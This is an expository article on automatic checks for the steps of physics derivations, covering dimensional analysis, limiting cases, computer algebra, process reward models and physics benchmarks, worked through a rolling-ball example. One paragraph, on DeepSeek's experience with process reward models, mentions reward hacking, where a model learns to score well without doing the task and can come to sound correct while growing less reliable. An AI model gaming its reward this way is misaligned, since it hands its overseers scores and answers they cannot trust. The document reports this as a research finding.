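# Dimensional analysis, limiting cases and computer algebra as automatic checks on the steps of physics derivations

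## What a physics derivation contains and why its steps need checking

A physics derivation is a chain of steps that starts from a description of a physical situation and ends in an equation or a number. Each step goes from earlier equations or stated facts to a new equation or claim. Students write derivations in exams, and theorists write them in papers. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now write far more of them than anyone can read.

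A computer can find some wrong steps without being given the right answer. Dimensional analysis checks that both sides of an equation are the same kind of quantity, since a length cannot equal a time. A limiting case is an extreme or special value of a parameter for which physicists already know the right answer. For example, a ball at rest on a slope tilted by zero degrees stays at rest. A computer algebra system, such as the free program SymPy, manipulates formulas exactly instead of numerically, so it can test whether one line follows from the line above. Each of these can serve as a step check, an automatic test that passes or fails a single step without a human grader.

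Anyone judging a proposed solution to an open physics problem has to go through its steps, because there is no answer key. On problems with a known answer, the best models now usually get it right. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that physicists re-examined 250 answers that the automatic graders of four physics benchmarks had rejected, and found the model at fault in only 12. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol averaged 87.5% on 54 challenges from CritPt, a benchmark of research-level physics, after the challenges had been checked and, where necessary, repaired. But the same group also set AI agents to work on several open problems in theoretical physics, and the agents have not fully solved any of them.

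### A ball rolling down a slope

A round body of mass m and radius R starts from rest and rolls without slipping down a slope, so that its centre drops by a height h. How fast is it moving at the bottom?

1. mgh = ½mv² + ½Iω². The gravitational energy that the body loses becomes energy of travel plus energy of turning. Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, v is the speed of the centre, ω is the angular speed, and I is the moment of inertia, which measures how hard the body is to set turning.
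2. ω = v/R. A body that rolls without slipping advances by one circumference per turn.
3. β = I/(mR²), so I = βmR². The number β depends only on how the mass is spread out: it is 2/5 for a solid sphere and 2/3 for a thin hollow one.
4. mgh = ½mv²(1+β), and therefore v² = 2gh/(1+β).
5. For a solid sphere with h = 0.70 m and g = 9.8 m/s², v² = 13.72/1.4 = 9.8 m²/s², and v = 3.13 m/s. (That v² has the same digits as g is an accident of the chosen height.)

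The first three lines are modelling steps, which turn the physical situation into equations by choosing laws, idealisations and variables. They assume that the ball is rigid, that air resistance is negligible, and that friction is strong enough to stop the ball slipping. Friction takes no energy away, because the point of the ball that touches the slope is momentarily at rest. None of these reasons appears in the equations. Together they are the derivation's physical justification, the case for using these laws and assumptions on this ball and this slope.

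Line 4 is algebra, and line 5 is mostly arithmetic. A reader could check the algebra without having heard of balls or slopes.

An approximation step replaces an expression with a simpler one that is nearly equal to it under some condition. The derivation above has no such step after the modelling, but we could add one by using the fact that 1/(1+β) is close to 1−β when β is small, which gives v² ≈ 2gh(1−β). This approximation is excellent for β = 0.01, but for a solid sphere it gives a speed of 2.87 m/s, about 8% too low. The formula is the same in both cases, so anyone checking the step must also check that β is small.

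Finally, the solver interprets the mathematics as physics. The equation for v² has two roots, and the solver keeps the positive one. The mass and the radius have cancelled, so a heavy ball and a light ball tie, but a solid ball beats a hollow one. Physicists also ask whether the result can be true. *Physics Supernova* (Qiu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the ultraviolet catastrophe. Classical physics predicted that the radiation from a hot body should grow without limit at short wavelengths, and this absurd result led Max Planck to the beginnings of quantum theory.

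Researchers on physics teaching divide the work similarly. The problem-solving models reviewed in *Evaluating GPT- and Reasoning-based Large Language Models on Physics Olympiad Problems* (2025) have four phases: representing the problem, selecting a strategy, executing it and evaluating the result. The first two, generally considered the most crucial in these models, are roughly what modelling covers. The boundaries aren't sharp, though. Writing I = (2/5)mR² looks like copying a formula from a table, but it also requires judging that the ball is solid.

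### Marking answers and marking steps

Outcome supervision trains a model, or selects among its solutions, by whether the final answer is right, while process supervision does so by whether the individual steps are right. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), an OpenAI study, compared the two on competition mathematics.

Outcome supervision is easy to automate when an answer key exists, because a program can compare the answers. But it can easily accept a solution with wrong reasoning. Suppose a solution to the ball problem opens with "the slope is frictionless, so energy is conserved" and then continues with lines 1 to 5. On a frictionless slope the ball would not start to roll, but the final number is still right, so the solution passes. This is a false pass, meaning that a check has accepted a wrong step or solution.

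Language models sometimes reach correct answers through wrong steps. *Multi-Physics* (2025), a benchmark of Chinese physics problems, includes a case in which a model wrongly assumed that two bodies had accelerations of equal size, got the direction of a force wrong, and still reached the correct answer. *EngTrace* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025) used a program to recompute the arithmetic that eleven language models showed in their solutions to engineering problems. The program flagged at least one wrong calculation in 23.2% of one model's correct answers, but in only 0.6% of another's. A domain expert upheld 171 of 189 such flags.

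Final-answer grading also produces false alarms, in which a check rejects correct work. Ansari and colleagues show a grader giving zero to a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the answer key had √6P/18, which is equal.

To apply process supervision at scale, researchers train a process reward model, a neural network that scores each step of a solution. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) defines it as a network that takes in the problem and the solution up to step t and returns a probability that step t is correct. Lightman and colleagues multiplied these probabilities to get one score for the whole solution. Six steps at 0.95 each give a score of 0.74, which falls to 0.08 if one step drops to 0.1.

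The network learns from examples that people labelled for this study. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, contains about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Labellers marked each step positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for steps that were technically valid but misleading or unhelpful. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (Hanada, 2026) reproduces one of the labelled solutions, for a problem that asks for the numerator of a fraction. The model correctly sets up x/(3x−7) = 2/5 and gets as far as 5x = 6x−14, but then writes x = 7 instead of x = 14. Labellers marked the first five steps positive and the sixth negative.

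For most of the project, the labellers stopped at the first negative step and recorded only where that error was. This saved money and meant they didn't have to decide whether a later step that follows from an error is correct. For example, if line 3 of the ball derivation uses the wrong β, the speed in line 5 follows logically from a false line, so line 5 could be called right or wrong.

The reward model trained on step labels was better at picking a correct solution from many candidates than the one trained on outcomes, and its picks were correct on 78.2% of 500 held-out mathematics problems. On 45 recent questions from AP Physics, an American school examination, the step-trained model picked a right answer 86.7% of the time, against 77.8% for the outcome-trained model. That is a difference of four questions, so it is weak evidence about physics.

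### What a physicist's label costs

Lightman and colleagues could label the final answers to their problems without humans, but they saw no simple way to automate the labelling of steps. To qualify, their labellers had to agree with the researchers' own labels at least 75% of the time on a screening test of 30 problems. A grader of physics has to follow the mathematics and also judge whether it applies to the physical situation.

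Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 392 model-written physics solutions for *LSR-Ben*, with an average of 12.6 steps, and had three people with physics degrees look for the first error in each. Each reading took about ten minutes and paid two dollars. At that rate, the physics set comes to about 196 hours and $2,350, excluding annotator training, rounds of discussion to settle disagreements, and the roughly 15% of solutions discarded across the whole project. That cost is manageable, but it covered only 392 solutions to multiple-choice questions, compared with 75,000 solutions in PRM800K.

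Fewer people are qualified to check harder material. For *Classroom Final Exam* (2026), a benchmark that spans several subjects, 17 experts with at least a master's degree spent 945 hours screening, revising and checking problems. They kept 449 with a verified line of reasoning, which works out to about two hours per problem kept. Experts also don't always agree. In the audit by Ansari and colleagues, two physics reviewers separately judged whether the model, the grader or the problem was at fault in 196 cases, and they differed on 56.

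Grading steps is difficult partly because physics problems have more than one good solution. A student can solve the rolling ball problem with forces and torques, without mentioning energy. The acceleration down a slope of angle θ is g sin θ/(1+β), which gives the same final speed as the energy method. A grader whose marking scheme is based on energy then has to follow an unfamiliar solution and decide how many marks to give it. *SeePhys* (2025), a benchmark of physics problems with diagrams, uses only outcome scoring, partly for this reason and partly because of the cost of annotating steps.

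The International Physics Olympiad uses expert step grading, in which physicists give marks to parts of a solution, usually against a marking scheme. Qiu and colleagues, whose human markers followed the official criteria, counted 205 separate scoring points in the three theory problems of 2025. *PhysElite* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports step grades for 18 models on Olympiad-level problems. Three language models did most of the grading, giving each step 1, 0.5 or 0, and human experts graded 800 responses to validate the scores. *PhysElite* argues that in physics an examiner learns more from the derivation than from the answer, and that the shortage of step annotations has held back training on physics problems.

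Process reward models trained on mathematics labels, which are plentiful, have so far worked badly on physics. Sun and colleagues scored models by the harmonic mean of their accuracy on flawed solutions and their accuracy on sound ones. The best process reward model they tested scored 78.3 on mathematics and 48.7 on physics. In the flawed physics solutions, annotators classed only 18.4% of first errors as miscalculations. They attributed 44.1% to faulty logic and 19.6% to wrong background knowledge, which a model trained on mathematics has had little practice in detecting.

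A machine can also label the steps, so that no human has to read them. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called Math-Shepherd, which has a model complete a partial solution many times and scores the latest step by the fraction of completions that reach the known answer. Because the score still depends on the final answer, a bad step gets a good score if the model often recovers from it, and automatic labels of this type can be worse than human ones.

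Hanada recounts that the Chinese company DeepSeek found process reward models useful for choosing among finished responses, but not useful enough in large-scale training to justify the extra computation. Its researchers had trouble defining what counts as one step. They also ran into reward hacking, where a model learns to get high scores without doing the task. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise warns that a scorer that rewards plausible-looking steps may teach a model to sound correct while it becomes less reliable.

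Step checks are attractive because a unit comparison or an algebra test takes very little computation, needs no labels, and does not depend on how convincing the prose is. However, neither check tests whether the equations correctly describe the physical system.

### Five planted errors

Which mistakes can a machine catch, and which need a physicist? Five errors, put into the rolling-ball derivation on purpose, make the question concrete.

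- (a) Line 1 has ½mv where it should have ½mv².
- (b) Line 4 has 1−β where it should have 1+β. The speed comes out as 4.78 m/s.
- (c) Line 4 has 1+2β where it should have 1+β. The speed comes out as 2.76 m/s.
- (d) The solver uses the hollow sphere's β = 2/3 for a solid sphere. The speed comes out as 2.87 m/s.
- (e) The problem specifies a frictionless slope, and the solver uses the rolling formula anyway. The solver reports 3.13 m/s, but the body slides down without turning and reaches 3.70 m/s.

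Checking against an answer key would show that (b) to (e) are wrong, but not why. Error (d), for example, gives 2.87 m/s, which is also the speed that the small-β approximation gave for the solid sphere. The two agree exactly, since 1/(1+2/3) and 1−2/5 are both 3/5. Nobody could tell from the number alone whether the solver had picked the wrong sphere or cut a series short.

Step checks test the equations themselves, which is where errors (a) to (c) occur. In errors (d) and (e), every equation is valid but is applied to the wrong object or slope.

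There is already some reason to worry about mistakes of physical principle. Gull and colleagues planted 60 misstated rules in solutions whose final answers were correct. Their deterministic checks flagged none of them, and each of four language models acting as judges called at most about a third of them errors. Strong models also make mistakes much like (e) unprompted. In a problem from the audit by Ansari and colleagues, a projectile explodes in flight, and GPT-5.6-Sol applied a centre-of-mass argument to the fragments' landing points in all four attempts. That argument is valid only for the fragments' positions at a single instant, and they can land at different times.

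## Dimensional consistency

An equation is dimensionally consistent, or dimensionally homogeneous, if all the terms it adds or equates have the same dimension. In the rolling-ball derivation, checking for this catches error (a), the missing square in ½mv, but misses the other four errors.

### Dimensions as lists of exponents

Mechanics needs three base dimensions: mass (M), length (L) and time (T). Every other dimension in mechanics is a product of powers of these, so three exponents describe it. In the order (M, L, T), the exponents are (0, 1, −1) for speed and (1, 2, −2) for energy. The International System of Units (SI) has four more base dimensions (electric current, temperature, amount of substance and luminous intensity), so the full list has seven exponents, but the method is the same.

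Multiplying two quantities adds their exponents. For example, mass times acceleration is (1, 0, 0) + (0, 1, −2) = (1, 1, −2), the dimension of force. Dividing subtracts the exponents. A pure number such as β has the exponents (0, 0, 0), and multiplying by it leaves a dimension unchanged. Every dimension has an inverse, with all the signs flipped, and the order of multiplication doesn't matter. Mathematicians call a set with these properties an abelian group. A computer can therefore check dimensions by adding and comparing short lists of numbers.

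A unit is a fixed amount of some dimension. The metre and the inch, for example, are both units of length. In *Incremental units-of-measure verification*, Danish, Orchard and Rice (2024) cite the Mars Climate Orbiter, a $327 million probe that NASA lost because software on the ground sent numbers in Imperial instead of metric units. A check of units would have caught the error, but a check of dimensions alone would have missed it, because a quantity has the same dimension in either system.

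### Checking an equation

| Operation | Requirement | Dimension of the result |
|---|---|---|
| a + b, a − b | a and b have the same dimension | the same as a |
| a = b | a and b have the same dimension | none |
| a × b, a / b | none | add or subtract the exponents |
| aⁿ | n is a pure number | multiply the exponents by n |
| da/dx | none | the same as a/x |
| ∫ a dx | none | the same as a × x |
| exp a, ln a, sin a | a is dimensionless | dimensionless |

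*Formalizing Dimensional Analysis Using the Lean Theorem Prover* (Bobbin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) derives the rule for derivatives from the definition. A derivative is the limit of [f(x+h) − f(x)]/h, and h must have the dimension of x because the formula adds the two. The rule for exp follows from its series, 1 + x + x²/2 + …. If x were a length, the series would add a number, a length and an area.

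Error (a) turns line 1 into mgh = ½mv + ½Iω². A checker takes it term by term.

1. mgh is (1, 0, 0) + (0, 1, −2) + (0, 1, 0) = (1, 2, −2), an energy.
2. ½mv is (1, 0, 0) + (0, 1, −1) = (1, 1, −1), a momentum. The ½ adds nothing.
3. ½Iω² is (1, 2, 0) + 2 × (0, 0, −1) = (1, 2, −2), an energy.
4. The equation adds a momentum to an energy, so it fails.

Two of the three terms have the same dimensions, which suggests that the error is in ½mv. In an equation with only two terms, a mismatch wouldn't show which one was wrong.

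The check has to run while the equation still contains symbols. Suppose the solver cancels m and immediately substitutes the numbers, which gives 6.86 = 0.5v + 0.2v² and then v = 4.74. If the solver writes "m/s" after 4.74, the wrong answer has the right unit, so checking only the unit of the final answer misses even error (a).

Software for checking dimensional consistency is easy to find. Martinez's *UnitDimensionValidate*, a function for the Wolfram Language released in April 2026, checks each part of an expression, including function arguments, and highlights any that fail. It cannot resolve symbols with undeclared dimensions.

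### Working out undeclared dimensions

Solutions rarely list the dimensions of their symbols, which makes them harder to check, and a letter such as T can stand for a temperature, a period or a tension. A program can often work out the missing dimensions from the equations.

Danish and colleagues extended CamFort, an open-source program analyser, to check dimensional consistency in scientific Fortran programs. The programmer declares the units of a few variables in comments, and CamFort infers the rest. One example is the formula for the position of a body under constant acceleration, x = ½at² + v₀t + x₀, where the programmer declares units for x, a and v₀, and CamFort infers those of t and x₀.

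Let t have unknown exponents p for length and q for time. The terms ½at² and v₀t must have the same dimensions, so (1 + 2p, −2 + 2q) = (1 + p, −1 + q). The only solution is p = 0 and q = 1, so t is a time. Both terms are then lengths, so x₀ is also a length.

If the programmer forgets the square and writes ½at, the condition becomes (1 + p, −2 + q) = (1 + p, −1 + q), which requires −2 = −1. No dimension for t satisfies this, so the checker reports an error.

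CamFort handles thousands of such conditions at once by treating them as linear equations for the unknown exponents. It puts the coefficients in a matrix and compares the matrix's rank (the number of independent rows) with its rank after adding the known exponents as extra columns. If the ranks differ, the equations contradict each other and the program contains a units error.

Unit inference can miss an error, though, by giving a constant whatever unit makes the equation consistent. If CamFort could assign seconds to the number ½, then ½at would pass as a distance. Inside functions, CamFort therefore treats nonzero numbers as unitless, except where the program assigns a number directly to a variable with a declared unit. The same problem arises in a physics derivation that contains an unexplained constant. If a language model writes mgh = kmv + ½Iω² without defining k, inference will give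 k units of speed and the line will pass.

Danish and colleagues tried the tool on three files from a widely used weather model with over half a million lines of Fortran and found a unit inconsistency in each. One file multiplied by 10⁻⁶ instead of 10⁶ to convert grams to micrograms. In another, some intermediate results for wind speed had inconsistent units. The third mixed a change in kelvins with a change in degrees Celsius, which is harmless because a change of one kelvin equals a change of one degree Celsius. Finding the microgram mistake required checking units rather than just dimensions, since grams and micrograms are both masses.

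### Proving the rules in Lean

Bobbin and colleagues proved the rules of dimensional analysis in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. They defined a dimension as a function that assigns an exponent to each base dimension, and proved that dimensions form an abelian group. The proofs reduce to facts about ordinary addition. For instance, a × b and b × a have the same dimension because adding exponents in either order gives the same result.

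The Lean library makes a quantity's dimension part of its type, the label Lean uses to check which quantities can be combined. Lean defines addition only for two quantities with the same dimension, so code that adds a length to a time doesn't compile. Lean initially rejects even F = ma, because it doesn't automatically treat force and mass times acceleration as having the same dimension. The library includes a conversion that proves the two dimensions equal.

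As a demonstration, Bobbin and colleagues define the Lennard-Jones potential, V = 4ε[(σ/r)¹² − (σ/r)⁶], which gives the energy of two molecules a distance r apart. The constant ε is an energy and σ is a length. They use Lean to check that V is an energy and to prove that it is zero when r = σ. But because σ/r is dimensionless, the exponents 11 and 5 would also have passed the dimensional check, and V would still have been zero at r = σ. The formal proof verifies the dimensions and algebra, but not whether the formula describes real molecules.

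### What dimensions leave undecided

If a dimensionally consistent formula relates n quantities whose matrix of dimensional exponents has rank k, the Buckingham Pi theorem lets us rewrite it as a relation between n − k dimensionless products of those quantities. Dimensional consistency does not restrict the form of that relation.

Six quantities could matter for the speed of the rolling ball: v, g, h, R, m and I. Their exponents are as follows.

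| | v | g | h | R | m | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| L | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| T | −1 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The three rows are independent, so the rank is 3 and there are 6 − 3 = 3 dimensionless products. To find them, look for powers of the six quantities whose exponents cancel in every row. Three independent choices are v²/(gh), h/R and I/(mR²), which is β. The theorem then says that

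v²/(gh) = f(β, h/R),

where dimensions tell us nothing about the function f.

Mechanics is needed to show that f is 2/(1+β), with no dependence on h/R. Errors (b) and (c) give 2/(1−β) and 2/(1+2β) instead, and both pass the dimensional check because they are functions of β. Multiplying 2/(1+β) by the seventh power of h/R would also pass. A ball that slides without friction has f = 2, so the check can't distinguish the sliding formula from the rolling one in error (e). Error (d) passes too, because a solid and a hollow sphere differ only in the value of β.

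The theorem rules out formulas such as v² = 2mgh/(1+β), because the mass can appear only in the ratio I/(mR²). A dimensional check is good at catching a stray or missing factor of this kind.

The dimensionless products are not unique, since v²/(gR) would have worked as well as v²/(gh), and the theorem doesn't determine which of them matter. *AI Buckingham* (Cheng, Zhang and He, 2026) describes a system for identifying the ones that do, in which a language model plans the analysis and numerical tools fit the data. In one test, on the flow of a conducting fluid through a magnetic field, dimensional analysis reduced six input quantities to two dimensionless products. Using data from 483 simulated flows, the system then found that one product was enough and that the magnetic field had almost no influence within the range of the data.

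Someone also has to choose which quantities to include. If a solver omits air resistance, the remaining quantities can still form a dimensionally consistent equation.

### Errors that leave the dimensions unchanged

A dimensional check never catches a wrong numerical factor or sign if the quantities themselves are right. *PHYBench* (Qiu, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of physics problems, gives the example of writing R − h instead of R + h for the distance from a planet's centre to a satellite at altitude h. Danish and colleagues mention that a flipped minus sign in scientific software has led to retractions from leading journals. The check also misses swaps between two quantities of the same dimension, such as the initial and final speeds, or the radius of the ball and the height of the slope.

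Torque and energy are different quantities, but both are a force times a distance, so they have the same dimensions, (1, 2, −2) in mass, length and time. A solver who confuses them can set the torque equal to the rotational kinetic energy, ½Iω², and the line will pass the dimensional check.

Dimensional analysis also misses some errors involving angles, because an angle in radians is one length divided by another and therefore dimensionless. Writing g cos θ/(1+β) instead of g sin θ/(1+β) for the acceleration down the slope still passes the check. So does mistaking a frequency in cycles per second for one in radians per second, which puts the number off by a factor of 2π.

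One possible remedy is to make angle a base dimension. Torque then becomes energy per angle, so the checker can distinguish it from energy. But the correct equation v = Rω now fails, because Rω has a factor of angle that v lacks. As a compromise, Martinez's function gives a warning, not an error, when an equation balances only if angles count as dimensionless.

The check loses most of its power in natural units, which particle physicists often use and in which the speed of light c and the reduced Planck constant ħ both equal 1. Speeds become dimensionless, lengths have the same dimension as times, and energy has the dimension of inverse time. A single number, p − q − r, replaces the three exponents (p, q, r) of a quantity. This number is 1 − 2 + 2 = 1 for energy and 1 − 1 + 1 = 1 for momentum, so error (a) now passes. Restoring the constants afterwards doesn't help, because physicists choose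 the powers of c and ħ that make the dimensions match, so the wrong term ½mv would become ½mcv.

A problem in Wang, Huang and colleagues' *CMPhysBench* (2025), a benchmark of graduate-level physics, shows which errors a dimensional check can miss. A particle of mass M decays into two particles of mass m, and μ measures the strength of the interaction. The lifetime is (8πM/μ²)(1 − 4m²/M²)^(−1/2). In natural units, M, m and μ all have the dimension of mass, and a lifetime has the dimension of inverse mass. The check would catch μ in place of μ², but it would miss 16π in place of 8π, or m in place of the first M.

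A calculation can be dimensionally consistent and still give an absurd answer. Eichenlaub and Redish (2018), in *Blending physical knowledge with mathematical form in physics problem solving*, describe a textbook exercise that asks what volume the water from evaporated sweat takes up. The solution manual followed the book's four-step procedure, which ends by checking the units and whether the result is reasonable. The manual treated the vapour as an ideal gas that stays in one place, but the vapour actually spreads through the surrounding air.

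### An early attempt with language models

In 2023, researchers began adding unit checks to solutions written by language models, but the first results were discouraging. In *VerityMath*, Toh, Puduppully and Chen (2024) had language models solve GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, by writing short Python programs. About 40% of the problems involve more than one unit, and the models did worse on these.

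In one example, a model had to find the price of two $30 shirts with a 40% discount. It calculated the discount on one shirt, $12, and subtracted it from the full price of two, getting $48 instead of $36. It had subtracted dollars per shirt from dollars. Shirts and dollars aren't physical dimensions, but their exponents add in the same way when quantities are multiplied.

Toh and colleagues had GPT-4 write programs that stored each quantity with its units and checked the units after each calculation, stopping if they didn't match. They kept the programs that gave the right answer, which covered 4,480 of the 7,473 training problems, and trained three small models on them. For comparison, they trained the same models on 6,877 programs without units.

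| Model | Ordinary programs | Programs with unit checks |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 70.4% | 68.2% |
| Code Llama 7B | 63.1% | 54.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 55.4% | 46.2% |

All three models did worse with the checks. The smaller training set may explain part of the gap, but false alarms were also a problem. The models wrote the unit records and tests themselves, and often got them wrong. For Mistral, a faulty check stopped a program that would otherwise have given the right answer in 2.3% of the single-unit problems and 8.0% of the multi-unit ones, or about 62 of the 1,319 test problems. Without those false alarms, Mistral would have scored about 73%, better than the version trained on ordinary programs.

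The design also gave the checks little chance to help during the test. When a check failed, the program stopped and the problem counted as wrong, with no second attempt, so a false alarm lost a point even though catching a real error gained none. Any benefit had to come from training, where writing down units may have taught the model to set up problems better.

### How often models make dimensional errors

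A dimensional check is useful only to the extent that models make dimensional errors, and the available counts of these are low. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers of 17 models on *CMPhysBench* into eight types of error. Only 49 of the 6,476 errors (0.8%) involved units or dimensions, and no model made more than six of these. Misused concepts and physical models accounted for 58% of the errors, and mistakes in mathematics or logic for 26%.

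The benchmark *Physics* (2025) reports similar results for a more recent small model, Qwen3.5-9B. Six types of error, none of them specifically dimensional, account for 169 of the 173 wrong answers analysed. The most common type, with 40 answers, is using a wrong law or model or neglecting an effect. Other studies don't count dimensional errors separately. Xu and colleagues, for instance, group unit conversion mistakes with arithmetic slips.

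Even a very small model usually gets the unit of the final answer right. *A Verifier-Guided Explainable Reasoning Framework* (Vo, Le et al., 2026) tests a system built on a 3-billion-parameter model, whose training reward included a term for correct units. On 274 physics problems, about 90% of its answers had the right unit but only about 40% were correct, so roughly half of its answers were wrong despite having the right unit.

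The counts may be low partly because some models already check dimensions as they reason. For *PHYBench*, Qiu, Guo and colleagues gave models a partial solution, with or without a planted error, and asked them to continue. DeepSeek-R1 reached the right answer 98% of the time from a correct partial solution, 64% of the time from one with a dimensional error, and 39% of the time from one with a wrong sign. *PHYBench* attributes DeepSeek-R1's recoveries to dimensional analysis and limiting cases, which often expose a wrong dimension but can miss a wrong sign. By contrast, DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason at length before answering, recovered from the wrong sign 97% of the time but never from the dimensional error.

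The counts may understate how many errors a dimensional check would catch. GPT-4o sorted errors by their apparent cause, so *CMPhysBench* would probably list a misremembered law as a misused concept even if it produced an equation with mismatched dimensions. Neither *CMPhysBench* nor *Physics* ran a dimensional check on the wrong solutions, so the share it would have caught is unknown.

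## Limiting cases and other tests against known physics

A limiting-case check can often distinguish formulas that dimensional analysis cannot, such as 2/(1+β) and 2/(1−β). It consists of a parameter, a value for the parameter to approach, and the result that should hold there. Course notes from MIT (2017) express this as an equation. If f is a formula for a physical quantity F, the limit of f as a parameter a tends to A must equal what one expects of F when a = A.

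In *Sensemaking of physics equations*, Hofmann, Klein and colleagues (2026) distinguish limiting cases, where a parameter approaches a value without reaching it, from special cases, where one substitutes the value directly. The distinction matters for teaching but makes little difference to checking, because in both cases the simplified formula has to match a known result.

### Three cases of the rolling body

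A physicist can work out the speed of the rolling body in three cases without using the general formula.

- β → 0. All the mass sits at the centre, so turning takes no energy, and the body ends up as fast as one that falls freely through h. This gives v² = 2gh.
- β = 1. This is a hoop. Every part of it circles the centre at speed v, so turning takes as much energy as travelling, and v² = gh.
- β → ∞. A spool can roll along a rail on its thin axle, with heavy discs hanging over the sides. Nearly all the energy goes into turning, so v² tends to 0.

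| Formula for v² | β → 0 | β = 1 | β → ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known result | 2gh | gh | 0 |
| 2gh/(1+β), correct | 2gh | gh | 0 |
| 2gh/(1−β), error (b) | 2gh | infinite | 0 |
| 2gh/(1+2β), error (c) | 2gh | 2gh/3 | 0 |
| 2gh/(1+β²), also wrong | 2gh | gh | 0 |

Both planted errors pass the tests at the two extremes but fail for the hoop. The formula in the last row passes all three tests, yet it gives 3.44 m/s for the solid sphere instead of 3.13 m/s. We can easily make more formulas like it by adding to the right answer any term that is zero at the tested values. So a finite list of limits narrows the possible formulas but doesn't determine which one is right. Hofmann and colleagues make the same point with the pendulum, whose period should not depend on the mass and should grow with the length l. Any formula of the form a√(l/g) with positive a meets both expectations, whether or not a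 is 2π.

Limiting cases are more informative when something else restricts the form of the formula. If an earlier line establishes that v² = 2gh/(1+cβ), with only c unknown, then the hoop alone gives c = 1. Knowing how the result approaches its limit also helps. For small β, rotation takes about a fraction β of the energy, so v² should be close to 2gh(1−β). Error (c) gives 2gh(1−2β), so it fails this test.

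Errors (d) and (e) use the correct rolling formula, so they pass all these limits. Catching (e), which applies that formula to a frictionless slope, requires the limit of vanishing friction. In that limit v² should tend to 2gh for every β, but the rolling formula does not depend on friction, so its v² does not change.

### Taking the limit by machine

The calculation is the easy part to automate. MIT's example is a particle of mass m pushed by a force F₀e^(−bt), which dies away with time. Its position is

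x = x₀ + v₀t + F₀t/(bm) + (F₀/(b²m))(e^(−bt) − 1).

When F₀ → 0, simple substitution gives x = x₀ + v₀t, the motion of a particle with no force on it. When b → 0, the force stays constant, and the last two terms should add up to F₀t²/(2m). Substituting b = 0 divides by zero, so a program has to expand e^(−bt) as 1 − bt + b²t²/2 − … first. The bt term in the expansion cancels the term that diverges, and the b²t²/2 term gives F₀t²/(2m). SymPy can take some limits like this one automatically, but not all.

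A program can also evaluate the formula near the limit. With F₀, m and t all equal to 1, and x₀ and v₀ equal to 0, the expected value is 0.5. Setting b = 0.01 gives 0.498, which is convincingly close. Setting b = 10⁻⁹ should give a result even closer to 0.5, but ordinary double-precision arithmetic returns about 28, because subtracting two numbers near a billion leaves only rounding error. A checker should therefore try several values of b and see whether the results converge.

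*Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) describes a similar method for checking whole answers. A model must write its final formula as a Python function. Other language models choose test inputs that span the physically meaningful range, and a program runs the function on them. The problems fix conventions, such as the signs in the metric, because otherwise two correct derivations could return different numbers. These tests rely on a full reference solution. When only a limit is known, the same kind of program could compare values near that limit, and the conventions would still need to be fixed.

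Someone still has to supply the known result. Hofmann and colleagues divide such checks into selecting a case, working it out mathematically and relating the outcome to the physical situation. Only the second step is mostly technical. A poorly chosen case makes the check uninformative. For a body falling through air, letting g → ∞ makes the terminal speed infinite, which is correct but reveals little. Setting the angle of a slope to 27° gives a number that nobody can judge without a measurement.

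*Can Theoretical Physics Research Benefit from Language Agents?* (2025) suggests that a language model can work through a special case when guided to it, but treats proposing a revealing one unprompted, such as setting U = 0, as a higher-level skill. If the model that wrote the derivation also writes the expected limit, the same mistake can affect both. For example, a solver who wrongly believes that a ball rolls on a frictionless slope will also expect v² = gh for a hoop, so the derivation will pass the check.

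### When limits mislead

A correct formula can fail a limiting-case test if the test assumes conditions the formula doesn't cover. Hofmann and colleagues give the acceleration of a block on a slope of angle α as g(sin α − μ cos α), where μ is the coefficient of friction. At α = 0 this is −μg, which is right for a block already sliding forwards, because friction slows it. A checker who expects a block at rest to stay at rest would wrongly reject the formula, which applies only while the block slides down the slope.

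The order of two limits can also matter. An example is the rolling ball on a slope of angle θ with friction coefficient μ, when the drop h stays fixed as the slope becomes gentler and longer. The ball rolls without slipping if μ is at least β/(1+β) times tan θ. With less friction it slips, and v² = 2gh(1 − μ/tan θ). If μ goes to zero first, v² = 2gh, and the speed is 3.70 m/s however gentle the slope then becomes. If θ goes to zero first, the ball rolls, and a solid sphere reaches 3.13 m/s however small μ then becomes. A reference limit for small μ and θ must therefore specify which goes to zero first or how the two shrink together.

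In a singular limit, setting the small parameter to zero changes the kind of problem. *Bridging Scales* (Yang, 2026) works through the example of waves scattering in a disordered medium. The equation for their energy density a contains a small number ε, which measures how far a wave travels between scatterings. In this equation, ε² multiplies the time derivative and ε multiplies the spatial derivative, so both disappear when ε = 0. The remaining equation requires only that energy travel equally in all directions and doesn't determine how it spreads.

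The remedy is to write a = a₀ + εa₁ + ε²a₂ + …, substitute it into the equation and match the coefficients of each power of ε.

1. The terms without ε show that a₀ does not depend on direction.
2. The terms in ε give a₁ from the slope of a₀.
3. The terms in ε² have a solution a₂ only if a₀ obeys a diffusion equation, and this is the result that physicists want.

Even then, the diffusion equation fails in a thin layer where two media meet. For one type of reflection and transmission, the density jumps across the boundary by a factor equal to the ratio of the squared wave speeds. A checker that required the density to be continuous would reject the correct answer.

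Yang argues that derivations like this are good candidates for machine checking. They reuse a few moves (choosing a trial form, substituting it, matching powers), and people who do them by hand easily lose a sign or misjudge the order of a term. A proof assistant such as Lean could in principle certify the individual steps, and Yang expects formalizing one difficult derivation to make related ones easier. The paper argues for a library of formalized derivations but does not build one. Such a library would have to record side conditions, such as the diffusion equation holding only away from boundaries.

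Intermediate lines are harder to test than results, because nobody knows in advance what a quantity like a₁ should do in an extreme case. The check has to wait until a recognisable quantity appears, which may be many steps after the error. The rolling-ball derivation is an exception, because the hoop case can test every line. The first three lines together imply v² = gh, and a fourth line containing error (b) implies an infinite speed, so the error must be in line 4.

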